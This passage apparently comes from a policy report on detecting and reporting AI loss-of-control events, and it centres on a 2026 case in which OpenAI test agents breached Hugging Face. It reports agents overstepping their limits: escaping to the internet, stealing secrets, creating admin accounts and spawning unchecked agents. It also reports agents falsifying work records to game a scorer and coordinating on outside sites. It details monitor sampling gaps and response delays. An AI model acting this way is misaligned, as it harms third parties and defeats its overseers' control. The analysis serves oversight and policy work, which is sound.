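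Much of this disagreement disappears if detecting the suspicious activity is treated separately from linking it to Hugging Face. OpenAI's tool found the activity on 19 July, and that alert led OpenAI to stop the runs. But by OpenAI's own account, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face only when they spoke to the company, which had already done its own investigation. The 21 July announcement blurred this distinction by presenting the internal discovery as part of the story of the break-in. It is still disputed whether Hugging Face's post prompted OpenAI to search its logs. If it did, OpenAI might have remained unaware for longer had Hugging Face not published it.

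### The intervals

The table below combines OpenAI's times with the dates Hugging Face published. Where a source gives only a date, the interval is in whole days.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 68 days |
| First unintended internet access, 26 May | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 54 days |
| Alert that did not stop the run, 27 June | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 22 days |
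| Internet access after the rebuild, 8 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| Entry into Hugging Face, 11 July | Last recovered action, 13 July | 2.4 days |
| Entry into Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI's recognition, 20 July | 9 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | OpenAI's recognition, 20 July | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | First runs stopped, 19 July | 5 hours 34 minutes |
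| OpenAI's recognition, 20 July | OpenAI's disclosure, 21 July | 1 day |
| OpenAI's alert, 19 July | Last related model shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

The total response time depends on which action counts as the first. It was 78 days from the message of 12 May to the last shutdown on 29 July, but 21 days from 8 July, when the agents got back online. OpenAI treats the events of May as background, and some of them did come from unrelated work. However, the research agents that set up the new message board on 8 July had trained while the old one existed. The 78-day figure is therefore the better measure of how OpenAI handled its early warnings, and the 21-day figure of how it handled an attack in progress.

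It is also unclear when the incident ended. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and blocked the test entirely the next day. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but OpenAI dates the end of all training and use of the model itself to 25 July. It then found another version from the same family, which it shut down on 29 July. Finding this last version took OpenAI ten days from the alert, even though the models were running on computers it controlled and its own engineers were looking for them.

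The record also has a six-day gap. OpenAI's list of key events has no entry between 09:16 on 13 July and 12:03 on 19 July, and METR's investigation covered nothing after 13 July. The delay did little harm if the agents were mostly idle in that time, but it could have done much more if they spent it working their way into OpenAI's systems.

### What officials knew, and when

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, though it did not specify the agency or the date of the report in its disclosure. Reuters' sources say the FBI knew about the intrusion before OpenAI noticed anything. If so, federal investigators heard about an AI-driven attack from Hugging Face at least several days before OpenAI understood its own role, but they did not yet have OpenAI's name.

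It is not publicly known when OpenAI told the federal government. On 23 July, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The official did not say when the briefing took place. Combs reported the same day in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that it was unclear whether OpenAI had notified the agencies responsible for cybersecurity. The FBI declined to comment, and neither the National Cyber Director's office nor OpenAI had replied.

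These statements show only that the White House knew within three days of OpenAI's recognition. It might have learned in a private call on 20 July or from the public announcement a day later, a difference that could be decisive for a government trying to act quickly. Six weeks of questions from Congress did not settle which it was. In a letter on 10 August, 29 members of the House asked OpenAI when it had learned of the incident, when it had fully stopped the agents and whether it had shared any information with government agencies (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked for answers by 24 August, and OpenAI replied on 31 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, noted that it named no agency or law enforcement body, and gave the company until 15 September to answer in full.

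Two House members proposed a bill within days of the disclosure, and Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee requested a briefing on 31 July. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 10 September, with 16 questions due by 1 October, and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour. That same day, 51 days after the public disclosure, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). These inquiries show how slowly outsiders can obtain basic facts when the developer holds the records, although legislative inquiries are not emergency response.

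### How far the case generalises

The agents were trying to pass a test. Both companies concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions, but METR's investigators thought most were looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Either way, their goal was narrow, and the only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests.

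OpenAI found that, besides Hugging Face, the agents had used only four accounts on four other services during the intrusion. The agents stored data, credentials and tools on outside services, but OpenAI's report describes no attempt to move a model's weights there. The models kept running on OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. The case therefore does not show how long it would take to stop a system that had copied itself elsewhere. Because OpenAI stopped the agents itself, the case also does not show how long a government would need to decide on a shutdown order and carry it out.

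It is harder to judge whether this case overstates or understates how long detection would take in future. OpenAI ran these tests without the monitoring it applies to its products. It has since added more monitoring and a rule that staff pause suspicious activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes, so a repeat of the same events should be discovered sooner. But the agents made little effort to hide from people. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, METR's investigators found that the agents had falsified records of their own work, at least in small ways. These falsifications targeted the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The agents also discussed their deceptions openly in their written reasoning. A system that tried to avoid its developer's attention could remain undetected for longer than 54 days.

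Two limits on the outside investigation make that question harder to answer. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so they did not examine the warnings from May. They also had to rely on AI systems they described as often unreliable for much of the reading. Their findings about what the agents did in July draw on more than a thousand transcripts and are fairly solid, but the account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own report.

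### Other incidents disclosed in 2026

In the weeks after OpenAI's case became public, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR has recorded dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions across the major AI companies, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. These disclosures make it more likely that the intrusion reflects a common weakness in how companies test their models. They provide almost no evidence about response time, because neither article gives the time between a model's first unintended action and its developer's discovery of it.

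House members had asked Anthropic some of the questions they asked OpenAI. Anthropic's reply did not address how often its models had acted outside their permitted environment in the past year, or whether it had told any government body, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). The letter of 10 August also mentions an incident at Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. A model there was told it had no internet access, but reached the internet through a setup mistake and a security flaw. The letter gives no times for that incident. Among these other incidents, only AISI's has a measured delay, about an hour between discovery and containment.

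OpenAI may have known that its agents were using outside websites to coordinate at least three weeks before it told the public about Hugging Face. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew by June and took steps to cut off access. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it had found out and why it had not disclosed the activity.

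## Detection inside the developer

A developer is normally the first party able to notice that one of its AI systems is acting without direction, because it runs the computers, logs what each agent does, and can often read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Customers, researchers and victims may also notice trouble with a released model, but they may not know that an internally deployed model exists. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal system that it did not plan to release and that appeared to be more powerful than its top model, Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Before then, officials could not have known to watch for trouble from Model 2 unless Anthropic had told them about it privately.

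The developer is best placed to notice a loss of control, but it may still be slow to do so. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did, but it could see only what happened on its own servers and could not tell whose agents were involved. A government that relies on victims to report an event will hear of it only after the system has begun acting outside the company.

### From a logged action to a stopped run

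Monitoring starts with a log of what an agent did. An automatic monitor, usually another AI model, reads the log and flags anything suspicious. A person then reviews the flagged records and passes anything concerning to someone who can stop the agent. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls this offline monitoring when the review happens after the agent has acted. Offline monitoring can shorten a loss-of-control event, but it cannot prevent the first unintended action.

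Some agents run without any logging, which delays both detection and attribution. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because of the deletion. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

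Where logs exist, the monitor may read only a fraction of them. According to figures reproduced on the blog rud.is, Anthropic's monitors read all the written reasoning from its common agent software, but only a quarter of the consequential actions by its common coding agents. For most other internal traffic in which a model used tools, one of the monitors read 0.2%. If requests were selected independently at that rate, this monitor would have an 18% chance of reading at least one of an agent's first hundred requests. At a rate of 25%, it would have a 94% chance of reading at least one of the first ten. The blogger adds that the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

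People can review far less than automatic monitors can scan. At Anthropic, a second automatic stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 records a week for staff to review. Some filtering of this kind is unavoidable. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over a million internal coding tasks and found overzealous agents rather than malicious ones, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. If such a monitor wrongly flagged one task in a thousand, a million tasks would produce a thousand false alarms, and reviewers would have to find any real event among them.

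Reviewers who mostly see false alarms may start to expect them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff sometimes dismissed valid automatic warnings as false positives. Those warnings were about faulty training tasks, so the mistake only kept bad tasks in use for longer. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an alert about a live agent, and the delay would add to the response time.

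An alert can also reach a capable engineer who lacks the information to interpret it. OpenAI's security tool raised the alert of 27 June because something was probing the research network for open connections, and the alert of 19 July because of unusual requests involving access rights. Both alerts showed what the agents were doing but not why. The agents' written reasoning would have explained much of this, but OpenAI mainly monitored such reasoning in internal coding work rather than research. The monitoring also failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those researchers knew what the test was meant to involve and could probably have recognised soonest that the agents had gone beyond it.

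Even when staff understand what is happening, they may not know who can stop it. In June, responders traced the alert to a particular run, but the on-call staff let it continue. OpenAI now plans to specify who decides to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties and allow work to restart. It is still developing criteria for which behaviour staff must escalate. Without clear authority, an engineer has good reason to wait, since halting an expensive run over a false alarm obviously wastes money, while waiting another hour usually does no harm.

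Stopping a run can take time too. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first stopped runs. OpenAI is building a tool that would let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by agent, task or type of work. It has not said how much of the delay came from investigating, deciding or carrying out the decision, so it is hard to know which improvement would have helped most.

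### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions, and under a new procedure the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those about a breach of a critical security boundary, go to on-call staff at any hour. If responders cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two 30-minute periods as separate, so an agent could continue for up to an hour after a monitor flagged it, even if everyone met their targets.

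An hour is short compared with the delay in the July case, but an agent can do a lot in that time. On the busiest day of the intrusion, the agents averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour. The hour also excludes any time before the monitor detects something, which was by far the longest part of the delay in July.

The rule could have made a big difference on 19 July. OpenAI's tool raised its alert at 12:03, so the rule would have required responders to pause the activity by about 13:03. An effective pause would have prevented the agents from reading 956 stored secrets at 14:43 and creating an administrator account at 16:48. But the responders connected the alert to ExploitGym only after it came in. Until they knew which runs were responsible, they could have paused them only by stopping a much larger share of the company's research.

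It is less clear what the rule would have changed on 27 June, when staff let the run continue despite a genuine alert. The new rule would have required them to pause it if the alert had counted as severe, but OpenAI has not finished defining its severity levels. A responder could also call an alert false because the behaviour seems harmless, even though the monitor described it correctly. The definition of a false alarm may therefore matter as much as the time limit.

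The rule still depends on people answering. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically when they do not.

### Testing a monitor with hindsight

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have caught the early activity if it had been running in July, and would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The agents first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have gone out before 04:38 on 10 July. They had returned to the internet just after midnight on 8 July, so the monitor would have had up to about 52 hours to detect them. If responders had paused the runs within an hour of the page, they would have had at least 23 hours to spare.

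OpenAI's claim is plausible because the agents discussed much of their misconduct openly in their reasoning, but it is weaker evidence than a live test. When OpenAI made the claim, its staff already knew which agents had misbehaved and what they had done. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it improve the searches in its investigation. A monitor built with the same lessons would probably do better on this incident than on a new one.

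A test on old records also leaves out the conditions in which people would have received the alert. OpenAI did not publish a false-alarm rate with its claim, so outsiders cannot tell whether the security team would have received one alert that night or dozens. An alert also does not guarantee a pause, as the June alert showed. In a more convincing test, the company would stage an incident during ordinary work without warning the responders or the people who designed the monitor. It would measure the time from the first staged action to the completed stop.

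OpenAI and Anthropic run part of such a test. They give their monitors artificial records of harmful actions that a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitors flag them. GovAI found that Anthropic published how often its monitor flagged these records, but not how many then passed the later filters and reached a human reader. OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged everything that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of artificial attacks that reviewers escalate and the time between an attack and its detection.

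Reading a model's reasoning is also useful only to the extent that the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Research by Anthropic and others has shown that it does not always do so, as Fortune notes. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and that other methods cannot yet fully replace readable reasoning. OpenAI's claim about July, even if correct, may therefore be a poor guide to how well its monitoring will work on later models.

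Weaker monitoring would also slow the later stages of a response. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* points out that people rely on the same kind of oversight to investigate incidents. A company that could see a model's actions but not follow its reasoning might stop one agent quickly but then spend days working out whether others were doing the same thing.

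### What Anthropic and Google have said

Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in using software to stop an agent without waiting for a person, at least in its own hacking tests. Its new monitor looks for a model that aggressively probes or tries to leave the test environment, or that unexpectedly obtains internet access. If the monitor recognises this behaviour, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic briefly paused its internal hacking tests while it built these protections, and it has added a similar monitor to its higher-risk training environments.

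Most other internal use of Anthropic's agents still depends on offline monitoring. By 31 August, the company had extended this monitoring to most of the use it had not previously covered, so the sampling rates in its earlier risk report may already be out of date. It acknowledged that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks outside testers to monitor their runs continuously, and to alert a person and end the run if a model goes beyond its permitted scope.

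Google DeepMind published its plan in June, before the OpenAI case. The plan assumes that a powerful agent might try to evade oversight, copy a model out of the company or set up an unauthorised deployment, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). The safeguards increase as models become more capable. A company would first evaluate what its agents do, then add monitoring and alerts, and eventually build systems that can restrict or shut down an agent in real time. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself* (2026) adds that Google counts a hidden, unmonitored internal deployment as a form of loss of control.

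Google's approach spares it from building the strongest controls before its models require them. It works only if Google can tell when its models need the next level of safeguards. OpenAI's agents were already attacking other companies' systems while its response still depended on engineers interpreting ordinary security alerts. A company that waits for clear evidence of such abilities before strengthening its controls could end up in the same position.

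None of the three companies publishes measured detection times for its monitoring or the results of emergency drills. Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that developers establish clear escalation procedures and practise them regularly. A drill would show whether the on-call engineer answers at night, can reach someone with authority and knows how to stop the right run. OpenAI's 30 minutes is a target, and there are no public figures on how often its staff meet it.

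The delays outsiders know about come from particular failures. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system during a test in January, about seven months earlier. A July scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three similar cases but missed the batch containing this one, SecurityWeek reported.

Failures that did not involve a runaway agent show a similar pattern. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for traffic from the contractors who give feedback on its models, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. In April 2026, contractors at outside firms used a stolen access key to reach Mythos Preview and other models. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem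 within 90 minutes of learning about it. These cases probably make typical detection look slower than it is, since a company has little reason to announce a problem it caught in five minutes. Still, they suggest that detecting problems earlier would save much more time than responding to them faster.

### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything the public knows about internal deployment comes from the developers. Anthropic's risk report is unusually detailed, but it appeared on 14 August and covered events only up to 15 July. The public version also omits specific weaknesses in the monitoring. This is sensible, because a model could later learn about them from its training data, but readers must then rely on the company's judgment of how serious they are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the trust that helps oversee the company could request an external review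 of the report but had not done so.

Members of Congress have been unable to get much more. OpenAI declined to give two House members the logs from the July incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must escalate an incident to company leaders. Without such rules, an official cannot tell whether a company is silent because nothing has happened or because no one has read an alert yet.

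Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's account of an incident against traces on other organisations' computers. Hugging Face's records, for example, helped to establish what OpenAI's agents had done. But such traces exist only when an agent leaves the developer's systems, and they help only if somebody notices the incident. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's comparison of OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, notes that Anthropic found its three July cases by reviewing transcripts, not because a victim reported them. Without that review, the break-ins might have remained unknown.

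Outsiders can learn much more when they have direct access to the monitoring or the logs. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. Such a test can reveal a monitor's weaknesses, but not how quickly staff would respond to a real alert. Outside scrutiny can also prompt a company to recheck its own records. Anthropic found the transcripts its July scan had missed, including the January break-in, while gathering material for METR to review.

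## How the government finds out

Officials can learn of a loss-of-control event from the developer or from someone else, such as a victim, a cloud-computing company, an outside researcher or an employee who speaks up. In the July 2026 case, the victim, Hugging Face, went to law enforcement at least four days before OpenAI recognised its own role. But the new laws on AI incidents mostly concern reports from developers.

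### The deadlines

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. According to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, a press release from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, the country has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. The bill would require reports. Several states have passed their own AI laws, and the European Union has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. China's rules cover cybersecurity incidents in general, not AI in particular, but they show how short a reporting deadline can be.

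| Rule | Recipient | What starts the clock | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | State office that oversees the law | The developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European AI Office | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | In force |
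| EU code of practice | European AI Office | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary; OpenAI has signed |
| US AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | The developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred | 7 days | Proposed |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Provincial internet regulator, for most companies | The network's operator learns of a serious incident | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | In force |

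California's reports can be slow to arrive, and they require little detail. Under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces online, a developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires the same four items but starts the reporting period earlier, so a company could not gain time by delaying a formal finding. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois has also set deadlines of 72 and 24 hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

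The federal bill would add a second delay, between the Commerce Department and Congress. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days for any other report. Congress might therefore hear of an ordinary incident 37 days after the developer did. The Secretary would also have to demand faster reports from companies when a risk is imminent or ongoing, but the bill sets no deadline for them. The bill went to a House committee on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

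The EU's AI Act sets no reporting deadlines in days, so its code of practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Next Web points out that it is unclear whether the reporting duty covers the July intrusion, because OpenAI says the model behind most of it was internal and never on the market. The AI Office does not publish the reports it receives, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one.

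Most countries have less than this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an assessment of 24 countries led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### What counts as an incident

A reporting deadline matters only if the law treats the event as an incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories to define a critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. Loss of control is one of the three. In California, it is reportable only when it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A developer that lost control of a model and regained it before anyone got hurt would have nothing to report under that category.

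The fourth category requires no injury, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit this behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face intrusion met all of these conditions, and thought the last would be the hardest to satisfy.

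California officials agreed that OpenAI did not have to report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI published its technical report about two weeks later, so officials judged whether the incident was reportable without the details that a report would have given them. Arnold and Llerena object to the law for this reason.

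A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, because notices about trivial faults could easily overwhelm a small agency. But the July case was not trivial, and a four-item report would have taken OpenAI very little effort. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

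The federal bill is much broader and would cover a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access, even if no one is harmed. It would also cover near misses in which only luck prevented harm. It exempts some behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking only inside a closed environment, so the July intrusion into a real company would probably have been reportable.

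Without a mandatory report, California had to investigate after the event to get the facts. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By 16 November, nearly four months after OpenAI's announcement, he had sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). These steps may deter future carelessness, but they come far too late to help stop an event.

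### When the clock starts

A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident, or becomes aware of it, does not limit how long discovery takes. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its model's January break-in, so even a one-hour deadline would not have produced a report before August.

The July case can be used to compare the deadlines by assuming that every rule had been in force and had covered the intrusion, and that each deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face.

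| Rule | Latest date for the report | Days after the agents entered Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| China, 4 hours | 20 July | 9 |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July | 12 |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | 14 |
| Federal bill, 7 days | 27 July | 16 |
| California, 15 days | 4 August | 24 |

OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, so only the Chinese deadline would have required a report sooner. The length of the deadline still matters, because under California's rule 15 of the 24 days of delay could come after the company knew what had happened. A system that doubled daily could grow more than 32,000-fold in those 15 days if it found enough hardware. Under the faster rules, most of the delay is the nine days before OpenAI knew, which a reporting deadline cannot shorten.

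The reporting period could have started much earlier if the law had covered the warning signs as well as the break-in. An internal team at OpenAI saw agents with forbidden internet access around 26 May. Under the federal bill, a report on that would have been due by about 2 June, more than five weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. A report on that would have been due by 12 July, one day after the break-in. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in.

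These earlier dates depend on whose knowledge counts as the company's. The team that saw the agents in May knew something that the leaders responsible for incident response apparently did not know in early July. The bill refers to what a "developer" knows or reasonably believes, but doesn't say whether one engineer's knowledge is enough. If only senior managers count, a company with poor internal communication gets more time than a well-run one. Counting every employee's knowledge would mean the company needs a quick way to pass worrying observations from research teams to the people who file reports.

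Regular reports avoid some of this difficulty because companies must file them whether or not anyone has recognised an incident. New York will require large developers to send a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree another schedule with the state. California has a similar requirement. Officials could learn from these summaries that a powerful unreleased model exists and what access its agents have. However, Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law requires a company to share its assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, the company has an incentive to assess less. They recommend minimum requirements and more reporting on unreleased models.

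### A short notice, then a full report

A company that has just discovered a runaway agent knows little about it. Its engineers have more urgent work than writing to a regulator, and their first explanation may be wrong. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders did not connect their alert to Hugging Face, so a full report written that evening would have described an internal incident and left out the attack on another company.

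Where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law require only a simple notice at first, and a thorough report once the event is over or when officials ask for it. Several of the rules already allow something similar. Developers in California and New York can amend their reports, the federal bill would require supplements as new facts emerge, and the EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

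The first notice need not explain the cause. A company could report that agents had gained internet access without permission, whether it had stopped them, and whom officials could telephone. OpenAI could have written that on 5 July. Companies would inevitably report some false alarms, and officials would have to read every notice, so the threshold for reporting still needs care. But a false alarm that takes an official ten minutes to read does much less harm than a real event that nobody reports for two weeks.

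Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reports for the most severe incidents, and think companies could have more time to report events like the Hugging Face intrusion. But severity is easier to judge in hindsight. When OpenAI's alert came, the company did not know which systems its agents had entered. Companies often learn how severe an incident is only late in their investigation, so uncertainty about whether the agents are contained would be a better trigger for a quick notice.

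Companies also hesitate to put early guesses in writing if prosecutors can use them later. The federal bill would bar courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that sent it, but agencies could still use the information to respond to a danger. This would probably make companies more candid. It would also make enforcement harder, although authorities could still rely on evidence they obtained independently.

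Reporting an incident quickly helps little if the report goes to an office that cannot act. California and New York may pass reports to the federal government, but neither has to. Arnold and Llerena expect federal agencies to take the lead when an incident threatens national security, and are puzzled that some state laws restrict sharing information about internal models. A developer could therefore meet a state's reporting deadline without the officials best able to respond learning of the incident.

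### Reports from victims

Victims may notice an event that the developer has missed, and they have a strong reason to report it because they want help. Hugging Face had made its report by 16 July but could not name the developer. OpenAI had known since 5 July that its agents had obtained access they should not have had. If one office had received both Hugging Face's report and a short notice from OpenAI, an official could have asked by 16 July whether the two were connected, which might have saved four days. No law required OpenAI to send such a notice.

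China's rules require the operator of the affected network to report an incident, so in a similar case the victim would have to report it within hours. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion between 11 and 13 July. If the breach had been serious enough to qualify, a four-hour deadline would have produced a report by 13 July at the latest, a week before OpenAI understood what had happened.

SB 53 already lets victims, like any member of the public, report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. A victim would also have to realise that an advanced AI model was involved. Hugging Face, an AI company with its own monitoring, could work this out within days. A hospital or a small business would be more likely to report the incident as an ordinary hack, and police would have little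 reason to connect it with an AI developer.

### Staff who speak up

Employees may know something is wrong before their company decides whether it is an incident. SB 53 protects certain staff who disclose serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. The attorney general may pass their reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The law's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR, although they are often better able than officials to understand a technical warning.

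A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain such informal channels can be. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job, and described being told that the problem was the manner of doing so.

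The public evidence does not show which account is right. A developer has good reasons to restrict some information, such as unfixed weaknesses in its monitoring, and an employee who shares it carelessly could do real damage. But the three researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Other employees who are unsure which conversations could get them fired may wait for permission to speak, even if the company never intended that.

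METR is not a government body, so the dispute concerns official warnings only indirectly, but much of what officials and the public know about the agents' behaviour in July comes from METR's investigation. Governments that want early warnings from staff would do better to offer them a confidential official contact who understands the technology than to rely on informal conversations between researchers.

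### Cloud records and open sources

An AI system that had left its developer's computers would need to run elsewhere, and could leave traces there. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied whether investigators could find such a system through open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. They used earlier research and interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, digital investigation and AI safety to list 12 observable traces, and rated each for feasibility and usefulness.

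One proposal is to start with three kinds of monitoring. Investigators could collect conversations that users have shared publicly and look for deception or disobedience. They could search internet records for unexpected connections or copies of a system, and watch traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. They could also compare what a system tells its operators with what it does.

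Bollinger and colleagues did not test any of these methods on a real or simulated event. They based their ratings on interviews and their own judgement, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework. They also conclude that open sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most revealing records, such as a developer's internal logs, are private, and outsiders can see much less of a system that runs entirely on its own hardware.

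The best evidence that one of the methods can work comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the centre examined more than 183,000 publicly shared conversations and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period, though some of the rise could reflect wider use of agents or more sharing by users. The method covers only products that the public can use, so it would have missed a model in internal deployment, such as the one behind most of the July intrusion.

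Even so, OpenAI's agents left public traces in their posts on the abandoned German website. The activity dated from May, but Reuters did not link it to OpenAI until September, according to Mission Local. Anyone who found the posts in June could have warned officials before the attack on Hugging Face. Open sources can also reveal that a model exists. Claude Mythos Preview became known in March 2026 through files Anthropic had accidentally left unsecured, weeks before the company announced it.

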